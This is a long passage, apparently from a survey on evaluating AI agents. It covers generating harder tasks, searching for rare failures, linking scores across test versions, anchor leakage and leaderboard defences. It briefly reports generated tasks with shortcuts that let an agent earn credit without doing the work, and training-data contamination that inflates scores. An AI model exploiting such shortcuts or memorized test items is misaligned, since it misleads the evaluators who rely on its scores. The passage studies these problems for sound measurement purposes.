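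Quotas by difficulty can make the overall score more accurate too. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected fixed subsets from four versions of SWE-bench, using earlier agents' traces to help estimate how informative each task was. They grouped tasks by the share of earlier agents that had solved them, gave each group its proportional share of the runs, and took the most informative tasks within it. With 10% of the tasks, the average error was 4.1 points, compared with 17.6 points when they took the most informative tasks without quotas. Duan and colleagues explain that choosing by information alone tends to select tasks that are too hard and too similar.

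Difficulty quotas don't guarantee coverage by subject, since the moderately hard tasks could be mostly coding. Before the test, the evaluator has to decide which distinctions matter, and each one requires more runs. Ten tasks that the agent has an even chance of passing, combined with a standard normal prior, leave a standard error of about 0.53. If the estimated success rate on a task is 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 74%. Partial pooling across types narrows this range but can hide an unusual weakness, so a type that matters for safety needs a larger quota than its share of ordinary work.

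Quotas alone don't ensure that two agents run the same tasks. A developer who wants to know which tasks a new version has fixed or broken can, for example, give every version the same four tasks in each quota of ten and choose the other six adaptively. If most of the comparison has to be task by task, a fixed subset with quotas is simpler. At Meta, a fixed subset of 200 questions with quotas was only 0.4 points less accurate than the best adaptive test.

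## Creating new tasks during the evaluation

An adaptive test can only choose among tasks that already exist. If an agent solves nearly all of them, the evaluator has to create harder ones. The most useful new task for measuring an agent's ability is one it has about an even chance of solving. An evaluator who wants to learn what can go wrong instead looks for tasks on which the agent fails, however rare they are. These two aims need separate methods, because a set of tasks selected for failure makes any agent look weak.

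### Extending a scale of difficulty

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) present Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which adds test items when a model is too strong or too weak for the existing ones. They tested language models, not agents, on four abilities: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following instructions with constraints, and sticking to a correct answer under pressure.

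Each item combines a plain request with up to three additions that make it harder, such as a role-play frame or a length limit. To build the scale, the researchers run each of nine reference models 40 times on every candidate item. They keep an item if at least one of the nine passes it in 20% to 80% of attempts, and estimate its difficulty with the one-parameter model. This leaves 183 to 416 items for each ability.

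A new model first takes an ordinary adaptive test. If its estimated ability falls outside the range of the reference models, a search begins:

1. The program picks a request and some additions, favouring choices that have worked well so far.
2. A template or a language model combines them into an item, which the new model attempts several times.
3. The item earns a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the pass rate. The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%.
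4. If the item was too easy, the program moves towards more additions. If it was too hard, it moves towards fewer.
5. After about 50 suitable items, the nine reference models attempt each one 40 times. Their known abilities then determine the items' difficulties on the old scale.

The method does not separately check that an item is solvable. A pass rate near 50% shows that it can be solved, provided the grader scores correctly.

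The last step is less precise for a model far above the reference models. Falcon-H1R-7B had an estimated ability of 3.6 at refusing harmful requests, compared with 1.05 for the best reference model. If Falcon passes an item half the time, the one-parameter model predicts that the best reference model will pass it about 7% of the time and the weakest about 1% of the time. In 40 attempts, the best reference model would pass about three times, so the estimated difficulty depends on only a few successes.

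When Wang and colleagues ran the search on the reference models, stronger models received harder items, with a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its items. They then tested five models from other families. In seven of the 20 combinations of model and ability, the model was outside the reference range, and they report results with new items for six of those seven.

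For these six, the estimate based on all the original items and the one based on the short adaptive test differed by 0.68 on average on the log-odds scale. Adding the new items to both reduced the difference to 0.31. Some of this reduction is automatic, since both estimates then shared about 50 items. The remaining difference is several times the reported standard errors, which are all below 0.05 because their calculation assumes the items' difficulties are known exactly.

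### Writing tasks where information is missing

SecProbe creates tasks for coding agents, which have to find and repair security flaws in a software project. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, decide which difficulty to aim for by calculating an *information gap* at each level of ability θ. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

G(θ) = share of agents with ability near θ / total information from the existing tasks at θ

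Suppose 20% of the agents have abilities near 0, where the tasks provide an information of 20, and 10% have abilities near 2, where the tasks provide only 2. Dividing each share of agents by the information gives gaps of 0.01 and 0.05, so the next tasks should have a difficulty near 2, even though fewer agents are there.

If no existing task fits, the program writes one. It uses a rough formula to predict difficulty from the type of flaw, the kind of software and settings such as the number of files, and updates the formula after each batch. Five language-model agents then build a task with the settings whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. They research the flaw, design an application, plan the attacks that the tests will try, write the code and review the result.

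Automatic checks decide whether to accept the task. A reference repair must score exactly 100 on the hidden tests, which shows that a solution exists. The vulnerable version must work normally but score between 15 and 75. When the program puts flaws back into the reference repair, the score must drop to 80 or less. After agents attempt the accepted tasks, a two-parameter model estimates each task's actual difficulty and discrimination.

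Luo and colleagues built 353 tasks at about $0.64 each and tested nine models in two scaffolds. The best agent solved 28.3%. Starting from the same 150 tasks, the adaptive method needed 94 new tasks to reduce the largest information gap to 30% of its initial size, compared with 178 for random generation and 196 for generating all the tasks at once. The adaptive method therefore needed about half as many new tasks, but the comparison favours it because the researchers judged success by the same gap that the method tries to close.

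A second experiment tested three models that had not been used to create the tasks or estimate their difficulty. Adaptive selection needed 140 tasks to reduce the typical error in estimated ability to 0.15, while random selection needed 181. This is fairer evidence, but it supports only selecting tasks adaptively, not creating new ones, because both methods drew from the finished set of 353.

The settings control difficulty only roughly. Luo and colleagues created easy, medium and hard versions of 30 tasks and had one agent attempt each version five times. Its success rate was 44% on the easy versions, 27% on the medium and 13% on the hard, but the three versions came out in the intended order for only 22 of the 30 tasks, compared with the five expected by chance. Evaluators therefore have to measure a generated task's actual difficulty rather than rely on the intended level.

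### Making existing tasks harder

In *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) started with 100 desktop tasks from the computer-use benchmark OSWorld and, over four rounds, replaced each task with a more demanding version. Their system separates a shared benchmark for comparing agents from *diagnostic* tasks, which it tailors to one agent.

For the shared benchmark, the program examines runs by three agents to find tasks that have become too easy, and it keeps a list of software functions that no task uses yet. GPT-5.5 then writes new versions of existing tasks, keeping the core of each and adding, for example, an exact value, a further step or another function. The program rejects versions that would take more than 85% of the 50-step limit.

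To check that a task can be solved, one language-model agent produces a correctly completed file or setting while another writes the grader. Neither sees the other's work at first. The grader has to accept the completed state and reject the starting state, and each agent then reviews the other's work. On 400 runs, the graders agreed with human judgement 84% of the time.

The method rates each task from 0 to 5 on seven demands, such as precision and the number of dependent steps, and uses the agents' scores to measure how hard the task turned out to be. It doesn't fit an item response model. The table gives the average scores, with partial credit, in the first and last rounds. The original OSWorld tasks used different graders, so their scores aren't comparable.

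| Agent | Used to guide changes | Round 1 | Round 4 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | Yes | 64.8% | 53.6% | 11.2 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | Yes | 61.7% | 44.6% | 17.1 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Yes | 61.2% | 49.3% | 11.9 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | No | 59.5% | 46.1% | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 56.0% | 44.0% | 12.0 |

The three agents whose runs guided the changes to the tasks lost 13.4 points on average, and the other two lost 12.7, so the new tasks were evidently harder for agents in general. By round 4, the tasks also covered 464 software functions, up from 127.

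Harder tasks did not separate the agents much better. The gap between the best and worst agents was 8.8 points in round 1 and 9.6 in round 4. The step limit may also explain part of the drop. Qwen used an average of 47.1 of its 50 steps in round 4, so many of its runs must have ended at or near the limit.

The diagnostic tasks work more like an adaptive test. The program raises one of the seven demands after a clear success and lowers it after a clear failure. If the cause of a result is uncertain, the next task leaves out whatever might have interfered. These tasks showed that Gemini had trouble applying changes consistently to many objects. Because each agent received its own tasks, Wang and colleagues use them to describe agents' weaknesses, not to rank the agents.

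### Searching for rare failures

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied agents that controlled a simulated car or a simulated human body. After only 300,000 training attempts, a typical body-control agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts. An evaluator who tested it 1,000 times would almost certainly have seen no falls.

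One method relies on earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often. A program learns from their training records which starting conditions tend to cause failure. It then samples many conditions, which takes almost no compute, and runs the finished agent only on the one it predicts is most likely to cause failure. If the agent succeeds, the program draws a new sample and tries again.

In the median case, this search found a fall after 33 attempts, while random testing needed about 3,100 times as many. For driving, it found a crash after five attempts instead of about 1,000. The method works only if the finished agent fails in similar ways to its predecessors, so it could miss a new kind of failure.

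### Existence and frequency

A failure found by a search proves that the agent can fail in that situation, but the rate at which the search finds failures is not the rate at which the agent fails in ordinary use. In the body-control experiment, the search found a failure once in 33 attempts, while in ordinary use the agent fell once in 110,000.

Suppose one candidate task in 1,000 causes a failure. A search of 10,000 candidates will find about ten such tasks, however common they are in ordinary use. But a firm that runs 100,000 tasks a month can expect one failure every ten months if these tasks make up one in a million of its total, and 1,000 failures a month if they make up one in 100.

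Uesato and colleagues show how to recover the true failure rate when the evaluator knows how likely each situation is in ordinary use. They weight each failure by the situation's probability in ordinary use divided by its probability in the search. For example, suppose icy roads make up 0.1% of ordinary driving and 50% of a search, and an agent crashes on 20% of icy roads and never elsewhere. In 1,000 test drives from the search, it crashes about 100 times, or 10%. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.02%, which matches the true rate of 0.1% × 20%. In 1,000 ordinary drives, the agent would crash only 0.2 times on average.

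With such weights, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 attempts to estimate the rate of falls to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. As with the weighted samples in the previous section, the search must give every situation that could cause a failure some chance of being selected.

When a language model invents an office or coding task, nobody knows how often that task would arise in practice. If the agent fails it, an evaluator could identify the condition that triggers the failure and count how often that condition occurs in a random sample of real work. If three in 1,000 real tasks meet the condition and the agent fails half of those, the failure affects about 0.15% of tasks. The estimate covers only that failure, and it depends on the evaluator identifying the right condition.

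### Testing why an agent failed

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a proposed explanation for an agent's failure is correct. It starts with benchmark tasks that the agent has failed and generates variations of them. When the agent fails a variation, a language model reads the record of the run and proposes a cause. The program then builds new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the subject, data or file format.

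For example, an agent may calculate a total from a spreadsheet and stop without saving the required report. A related task might ask for the results of a database query in a different kind of file. If the agent again does the calculation but doesn't save the file, this suggests that the error isn't specific to the first task. ProbeAgent attributes an error to the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the related tasks, with a minimum of three tasks.

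Of the 119 explanations that Huang and colleagues tested, only 20 reached the two-thirds threshold. Another 26 recurred in some of the related tasks, 48 recurred in none, and 25 had too few related tasks to judge. A plausible explanation of one failed run is therefore weak evidence of a general fault.

The method collected 1,244 failures from 22 agents. An agent's count can't serve as its score, because the searches used different tasks and went to different depths. In the same scaffold, the searches recorded 87 failures for Kimi K3 and 11 for Claude Opus 4.8. But when the researchers ran agents on the same five tasks, Kimi K3 had the lowest failure rate, 22.2% in 18 attempts.

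### Broken and unnatural tasks

Automatic checks miss many faults in generated tasks. ProbeAgent first checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. Of 1,451 candidate versions, 349 failed this check. A language model then reviewed the other 1,102 and rejected 638, or 58%. The most common fault was a shortcut that let an agent earn credit without doing the intended work. A manual audit of 20 tasks that passed both checks found that six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

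Searching for failures makes this problem worse, because every agent fails an impossible task. Suppose 2% of 10,000 candidates are impossible and the agent fails 1% of the rest. The search returns 200 false failures and 98 real ones. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), human reviewers confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures that automatic judges had flagged.

Faulty graders can also cause a method that looks for tasks of medium difficulty to pick bad ones. If a grader accepts correct work only half the time, perhaps because of an unstated formatting rule, a capable agent passes about 50% of its attempts. The task then looks ideally matched to the agent's ability when it is measuring luck. Checking whether stronger agents pass more often would expose the fault.

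Other tasks are valid but unlike real work. SecProbe's typical project has about 1,000 lines of code and several planted flaws. Security experts rated the projects' realism at 4.1 out of 5, the lowest of their six ratings. Evaluators can still use tasks like these to rank agents by ability, but they can't treat the success rate as an estimate of success on real work unless the suite is representative of that work.

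### Shared blind spots and unfair comparisons

A model that writes tasks may miss the same problems as the agent under test. If it doesn't account for time zones, it won't write a scheduling task that tests for them. It may also write a reference solution that ignores them, and an agent that makes the same mistake would pass. In ProbeAgent, GPT-5.6 Sol builds and reviews the tasks, explains the failures and judges whether they recur. It is also one of the models under test. Huang and colleagues don't measure how this overlap affects the results.

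GPT-5.5 also wrote the desktop tasks on which it was tested. It came last in rounds 1 and 4, so it had no obvious advantage. But it had also come last on the original, human-written tasks, so it may still have had a smaller one. To test this directly, evaluators could have two unrelated models write separate sets of tasks and check whether each model does better, relative to other agents, on its own set.

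Selecting tasks because one agent fails them can also make a comparison unfair. Suppose agents G and H each solve 80% of 1,000 tasks, and their failures are unrelated. If an evaluator keeps only the 200 tasks that G failed, G scores 0% on them and H about 80%, although the two are equally good. If some of G's failures were bad luck, having it attempt the tasks again reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

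An item response model can adjust for tasks that are harder for everyone, but not for tasks that exploit one agent's weakness. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation reduces this problem by having the nine reference models attempt the new items. If an item is hard for the new model only because of an unusual weakness, the reference models will solve it more often and its estimated difficulty will drop. That makes the item fairer for comparing other models, but the new model's ability estimate is still distorted by a test full of items chosen for its weakness.

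### When further rounds stop helping

Developers can also train on the failures a search finds. In a *dynamic benchmark*, people look for examples that the current model gets wrong, developers add these to the training data and train a new model, and the cycle repeats. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses whether models keep improving under this procedure.

Their theory covers classifiers, which assign each example to a category, and makes these assumptions:

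- A perfect classifier exists among those the developers can choose.
- The data are unlimited, and people can find all the errors of the current classifier.
- In each round, developers reach an error rate of at most ε on the current data. These data give equal weight to the starting data and to each set of errors found so far.
- The final prediction is a majority vote of the classifiers from all rounds.

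If the starting data match the examples of interest, three rounds reduce the error from about ε to a constant times ε². The majority vote of the three classifiers is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong. The first classifier is wrong on at most ε of all examples. These errors make up half the data in round two, and the second classifier is wrong on at most ε of that data, so it can repeat at most a fraction 2ε of the first one's errors. Both are therefore wrong on at most 2ε² of all examples.

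The starting data have the other half of the weight in round two, so the second classifier's overall error is at most 2ε. In round three, each of the three parts has a third of the weight, so the third classifier repeats at most a share 3ε of either earlier set of errors. It is therefore wrong together with the first classifier on at most 3ε² of the examples, and with the second on at most 6ε². The first two are both wrong on at most 2ε², so the vote is wrong on at most 11ε² of the examples, or 0.11% if ε is 1%.

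More rounds do not improve the guarantee. For any number of rounds from three upwards, and any weights for the data or the votes, Shirali and colleagues construct cases in which the error stays at or above ε²/8. As errors accumulate, each old set of errors makes up a smaller share of the data, so a later classifier can fail on it again and still reach an overall error rate of ε. This is a worst-case result, and further rounds may help in practice. But in their simulations on a set of pictures and a set of sentence pairs, the error levelled off above zero on both, although a perfect score was possible.

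Wrong labels make this problem worse. If more than a fraction ε of the examples have random labels, no classifier can learn them, so people looking for the classifier's errors keep finding these examples. Shirali and colleagues prove that such examples can eventually make up a substantial part of the data. A benchmark that keeps adding tasks that agents fail would probably collect broken tasks in the same way.

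Running the three-round process three times and combining the results lowers the guaranteed error to the order of ε³. This requires nine rounds of data collection, and the researchers doubt that going further would be practical.

The theorem limits what developers can gain by training on the errors found, but it doesn't limit how long a test can remain informative. An evaluator who only wants to measure agents can keep adding harder tasks as long as someone can verify the solutions, but then has to compare agents that took different versions of the test.

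## Putting scores from different tests on one scale

Suppose one agent solves 60% of last year's version of a test and another solves 50% of this year's. The second agent may be weaker, or its tasks may have been harder. The evaluator can't tell which from the percentages alone and needs something that connects the two versions.

### Common tasks, common agents or a common model

Examiners in education usually connect versions of a test through common questions. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) describes the standard design, in which every student answers a shared set of questions, called the *anchor*, as well as the questions in their own version. If this year's students do better on the anchor, they are more able, and the evaluator can subtract that advantage before comparing the difficulty of the two versions. An anchor is unnecessary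 if the two groups are equally able, but this is rarely true of agents released a year apart.

An evaluator can also use agents as the anchor by running some old agents on the new version of a test and seeing how their results change. This works better with agents than with students, who remember the first test, because an agent with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from a run. For revised benchmarks, *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running the same agents on both versions, with the same tasks where possible, and otherwise treating the versions as separate tests.

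A few systems scored on both versions of a test may not be enough to put the versions on one scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift between two versions would take about 23 to 31 shared systems, while its comparison of METR's two time-horizon suites had seven. The paper recommends choosing shared systems from several model families and across the whole range of scores.

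Shared test-takers can also connect parts of one large test. For ATLAS, an adaptive test of language models, Li, Tang and colleagues (*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, 2026) split each benchmark into groups of at least 100 questions and estimated the difficulties in each group separately. Every model had answered every question, so they could use the models' results to put the groups on one scale.

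A shared item response model can also put agents on one scale when they were tested on entirely different tasks, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* does. The earlier results used to estimate the tasks' difficulties then link the agents.

Without such a connection, examiners sometimes adjust for background information such as school grades. This assumes that students with the same grades would get the same distribution of scores on a given version, whichever year they belong to. In simulations, Vařejková and colleagues found that the adjustment introduces bias if the background information comes from tests of different difficulty. An evaluator who adjusts for agents' scores on a second benchmark has the same problem if that benchmark has changed too, and should equate its versions first.

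### Equating and looser linking

*Equating*, in the strict sense, requires two versions of a test to measure the same ability equally well, so that a test-taker has no reason to prefer either. *Linking* is the broader term for any conversion between scales, even between tests that measure somewhat different things.

A 50-task suite and a 500-task suite drawn from the same population give an agent the same expected score, but they don't meet the strict standard because a weak agent is more likely to score high by luck on the shorter one. Differences in content are a bigger obstacle. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the exam-style benchmark MMLU, changed the subject matter, the answer choices and the amount of reasoning required. A formula may convert average scores between the two fairly well and still be wrong about a particular model.

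### The linking formula and a leaked anchor

An item response model leaves the zero point and, in the two-parameter version, the unit of its scale open. Two separately fitted versions therefore have different scales even if they measure the same ability. A linear formula converts one to the other:

θ(old scale) = A × θ(new scale) + B

The same formula converts task difficulties, but discriminations are divided by A. A and B are the *linking constants*. In the one-parameter model, A is 1 and B is the average difference between the anchor tasks' difficulties on the two scales.

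| Anchor task | Old scale | New scale | Old minus new | New scale after a leak | Old minus new after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.83 | 0.83 |

Without a leak, the evaluator adds 0.5, and an ability of 1.2 on the new scale becomes 1.7 on the old one. If the hard task has leaked into the training data of the newer agents, they solve it more often, and its difficulty on the new scale drops to −0.5. The evaluator then adds 0.83, and the same agent gets an ability of 2.03, which is 0.33 too high. On a task with a true success rate of 50%, this error would raise the predicted rate to 58%.

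Every agent that took the new version gets the same extra 0.33, even one that never saw the leaked task. The order of the new agents doesn't change, but they all look better than they should compared with last year's agents.

The error is larger if the evaluator also estimates A. The *mean-sigma* method sets A to the ratio of the standard deviations of the anchor difficulties on the two scales. The leak pulls the three new difficulties closer together, which makes A 1.73 and B 1.44. The ability of 1.2 then becomes 3.52. In a one-parameter link with 30 anchors, the leak would shift the result by only 0.03.

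Taking the median of the three differences instead of the mean gives 0.5, the right answer. More elaborate robust methods also reduce the influence of outlying anchors, but they depend on most anchors being sound. If all three tasks had leaked and become easier by the same amount, the differences would match and the link would still be wrong.

### Why reusing anchors is risky

A task can connect two versions of a test only if both versions use it, and every use gives it another chance to end up in training data. Keeping these anchor tasks secret reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an evaluator who tests a hosted model has to send the task's text to the developer's servers.

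Spreading use across more tasks also helps. ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative questions instead of always taking the best one. Li and colleagues do this to avoid relying too much on particular types of question, but it also keeps any single question from appearing in nearly every test.

Using old agents as the anchor avoids the dilemma because the evaluator can replace every task. But the old agents have to remain available. A provider restricted access to a model version during the study for *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested language models as essay graders.

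### Finding anchors that have changed

Rewording a task can reveal whether a model has memorized it. A model with the necessary skill should do about equally well on both wordings, so a higher score on the original suggests memorization. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, first tried this on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Compared with a copy of the same model without that training, these models gained an extra 6 to 23 points on the original wording, depending on the training. The method flagged 62% to 75% of the models in each group, but neither of the two models trained only on legitimate data.

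The comparison with a clean model is essential because rewording can make a question harder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions. The method missed models trained on the reworded questions, but a 33-point gap between their scores on those questions and on newly written ones revealed them.

Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on 3,691 questions. Rankings on the original and reworded questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In their simulations, the order changed much only when a leak favoured half of the models by about 16 points on half of the questions.

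This is reassuring for a leaderboard of models that have all had similar exposure to the test, but less so for links between years, where one group of agents may date from before a leak and the other from after it. The study tested models such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 on answering questions, and agents may memorize long tasks differently.

An anchor may also suit one model family better than others. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for questions that work alike across families, using three rounds of *purification*. Each round estimates ability from the current selection, rechecks all the questions for family differences, and makes a new selection. The paper chooses questions using models from half of the developers and scores models from the other half, so that no developer's results influence the selection used to judge its models.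 It does this to check a ranking, but the same precaution would help in choosing anchors for a link.

Sometimes scores change because the grader changed, not the agents. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that upgrading a grader to a newer version of the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Having each version grade the same 20 essays caught four of the five shifts. An evaluator can do the same with stored agent runs, without running the agents again.

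### Limiting what repeated scores reveal

Hidden answers can leak through scores. Suppose a competition hides 4,000 yes-or-no answers and reports the accuracy of every submission. A participant submits 1,000 random lists of answers, keeps the roughly 500 that score above 50%, and takes the majority answer to each question. Each list kept is barely better than chance, but the majority would match about 61% of the hidden answers. On any other set of questions, the participant would still score about 50%.

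In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe this attack and a defence against it. Their Ladder mechanism keeps each participant's best published score. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the mechanism publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again. With a margin of five points, a participant can see only about 20 improvements between 0% and 100%, however many submissions they make.

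With k submissions and n test cases, the attack inflates ordinary scores in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error, with a suitable margin, grows at most in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 4,000 test cases, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the inflation of ordinary scores by ten and the Ladder's error bound by about 1.1.

A second version sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If two versions of an agent get different results on 10% of the tasks, the margin would be about 1.4 points on a suite of 500 tasks and 3.9 points on a suite of 66. The developer of a slightly better agent would therefore often see no change.

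Blum and Hardt also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a competition website. The rankings were very close to the originals, with no statistically significant differences. But little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the test mainly shows that the mechanism does no harm. The evidence that it protects a leaderboard comes from the proof and a simulated attack.

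Keeping one best score per participant works only if nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder limits only what people can learn from scores, so a developer who can read an agent's tasks in server logs can still write solutions and train on them.

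### Updating a question bank every quarter

Duolingo's English test uses automatically generated questions, and its question bank changes continuously. Refitting the item response model to all past answers at every update is expensive and can require more memory than is available. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, instead fit each period separately and then combine the results:

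1. For each period, the model produces many plausible sets of question difficulties and discriminations.
2. A screening step removes anchors with unstable estimates. It then fits a provisional link, drops the tenth of the anchors that fit worst, and repeats this up to five times.
3. For each plausible set, the program finds the A and B that best match the anchors' curves to those of a reference period. Anchors with more answers count for more, and those that disagree with the rest count for less.
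4. The program combines the converted estimates for each question, giving more weight to the precise ones.

Repeating the third step for every plausible set carries the uncertainty of the link into the final estimates. Each period's estimate includes the model's starting assumption about the question, so the last step needs a correction that counts that assumption only once. Suppose the answers from each of four periods contribute a precision (1 divided by the variance) of 1, and the starting assumption contributes 2. Adding the precisions of the four estimates gives 4 × (1 + 2) = 12, but counting the assumption once gives 4 + 2 = 6. Without the correction, the standard error would be too small by a factor of about 1.4.

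The method assumes that different people take the test in each period, that each question depends on one ability, that the anchors as a group have not changed, and that bell curves describe the estimates well. Jewsbury and colleagues compared it with a single fit to a full year of data, with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers in each quarter. Estimates from the two methods correlated at 0.998 for difficulty and 0.991 for the logarithm of discrimination. The reported uncertainties were on average 2% to 9% too small, depending on the parameter and on how many answers a question had.

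The comparison shows that the shortcut reproduces the full calculation, but not that the anchors were sound, since a leaked question could bias both results. The third assumption allows individual anchors to change if the changes roughly cancel out, but leaks all make tasks easier, so their effects would not cancel. Agent benchmarks would also violate the first assumption whenever the same agent appears in several periods. They have hundreds of test-takers at most, while Duolingo has hundreds of thousands.

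### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts whole benchmarks on one scale by using models that were tested on several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which applies the two-parameter model to benchmarks instead of tasks, so each benchmark has one difficulty and one discrimination. The paper's data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. An old model and a new one may share no benchmark, but a chain of other models and benchmarks still connects them.

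In the current version, Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the two were at 1 and 2 on the raw scale, a model at 2.5 would get an index of 160. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about how far the model is above or below a benchmark's difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has higher discrimination, so a rise in the index from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

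A model's index can change without any new result for that model, because new data for other models alter the fit (Epoch AI, *FAQ*). A comparison between last year's model and a current one should therefore use indexes from the same update.

The method assumes that one number describes each model's capability, that a benchmark is equally difficult for all models of the same capability, and that the benchmarks have enough models in common. Ho and colleagues tested the scale's stability by refitting it 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks. The median estimate of the leading models' improvement was 0.54 units a year on the original scale, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. The main analysis gave 0.55. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

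The index fits individual benchmarks less well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation on those with more than 25 scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. These differences contradict the assumption of a single capability, but the evidence for a shared component, discussed in the section on reliability, helps explain why the index works as well as it does.

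Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers' attention to certain benchmarks distorts the scale. They estimated capabilities once from benchmarks that leading developers report and once from benchmarks that those developers don't report. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, about a fifth of a year's progress, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

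The same approach can put tasks and agents from a single suite on one scale. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, sets the agent Kimi K2.7 at 0 and makes ten points equal to one unit of log-odds. The fit uses how far each run fell below or rose above a human solution, so a near miss counts for more than a run that falls far short. The agents rank in almost the same order as they do by pass rate, but linking matters more when agents have taken different tests.

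### Balance of Benchmarks

Combining benchmarks into an index requires deciding how much each one counts. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in their fit, even though the underlying results would be the same. Lin and Lin (2026) address this in *Balance of Benchmarks* by giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions.

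They first fit a curve for each benchmark, much as the Epoch index does. They then use a language model to convert each benchmark's description into numbers, and use those numbers to calculate a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair. A benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all benchmarks, including itself. If two identical benchmarks have zero similarity to all the others, each gets a weight of 1/2, so together they count as one benchmark. If their similarity to each other were 0.5 instead, each would get about 0.67, for a total of 1.33.

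Lin and Lin tested this on WildScores, a collection of 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which covers only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. When they added complete copies of a benchmark, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking, compared with 1.95 under equal weights.

The advantage can reverse when models report different benchmarks. If a benchmark appears five times, each copy gets a fifth of the weight, so the benchmark counts only a fifth as much as it should for a model that reports one copy. Lin and Lin calculated the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it reports, and this removed the reversal in their tests with copied benchmarks.

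The scale was also tested on how well it predicted rankings on benchmarks left out of the fit. Using all the remaining benchmarks instead of a selection of ten raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.804 to 0.839 among models with at least three scores on the selected ten. With equal weights, the correlation was 0.840, so the similarity weights protect against duplicates but don't improve prediction. A simpler linear model reached 0.849. The full version's accuracy also depends on stopping the fit after six rounds; its predictions were worse after 48.

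The method assumes that benchmarks with similar descriptions measure similar things. A benchmark and its harder successor may have nearly the same description, even though the first distinguishes among weak models and the second among strong ones. Reducing the weights of these benchmarks would then discard useful information about both groups of models.

### What linking cannot repair

A link can't make two tests measure the same ability. In the first section's invented example, agent A solves 80% of coding tasks and 40% of web tasks, while B solves 60% of each. Suppose the old test contains only coding tasks and the new one only web tasks, and A is the only agent that has taken both. A's odds of success are six times higher on the old test (4 compared with 2/3), so the evaluator concludes that the new test is harder by that factor. B's odds on the new test are 1.5, which the link converts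 to 9, or a 90% success rate on coding, when the true rate is 60%. If B were the only agent that had taken both, the tests would seem equally hard, and A's predicted success rate on coding would be 40% instead of 80%. Linking the tests through more agents would make the conversion right on average, but it would still be wrong for both A and B.

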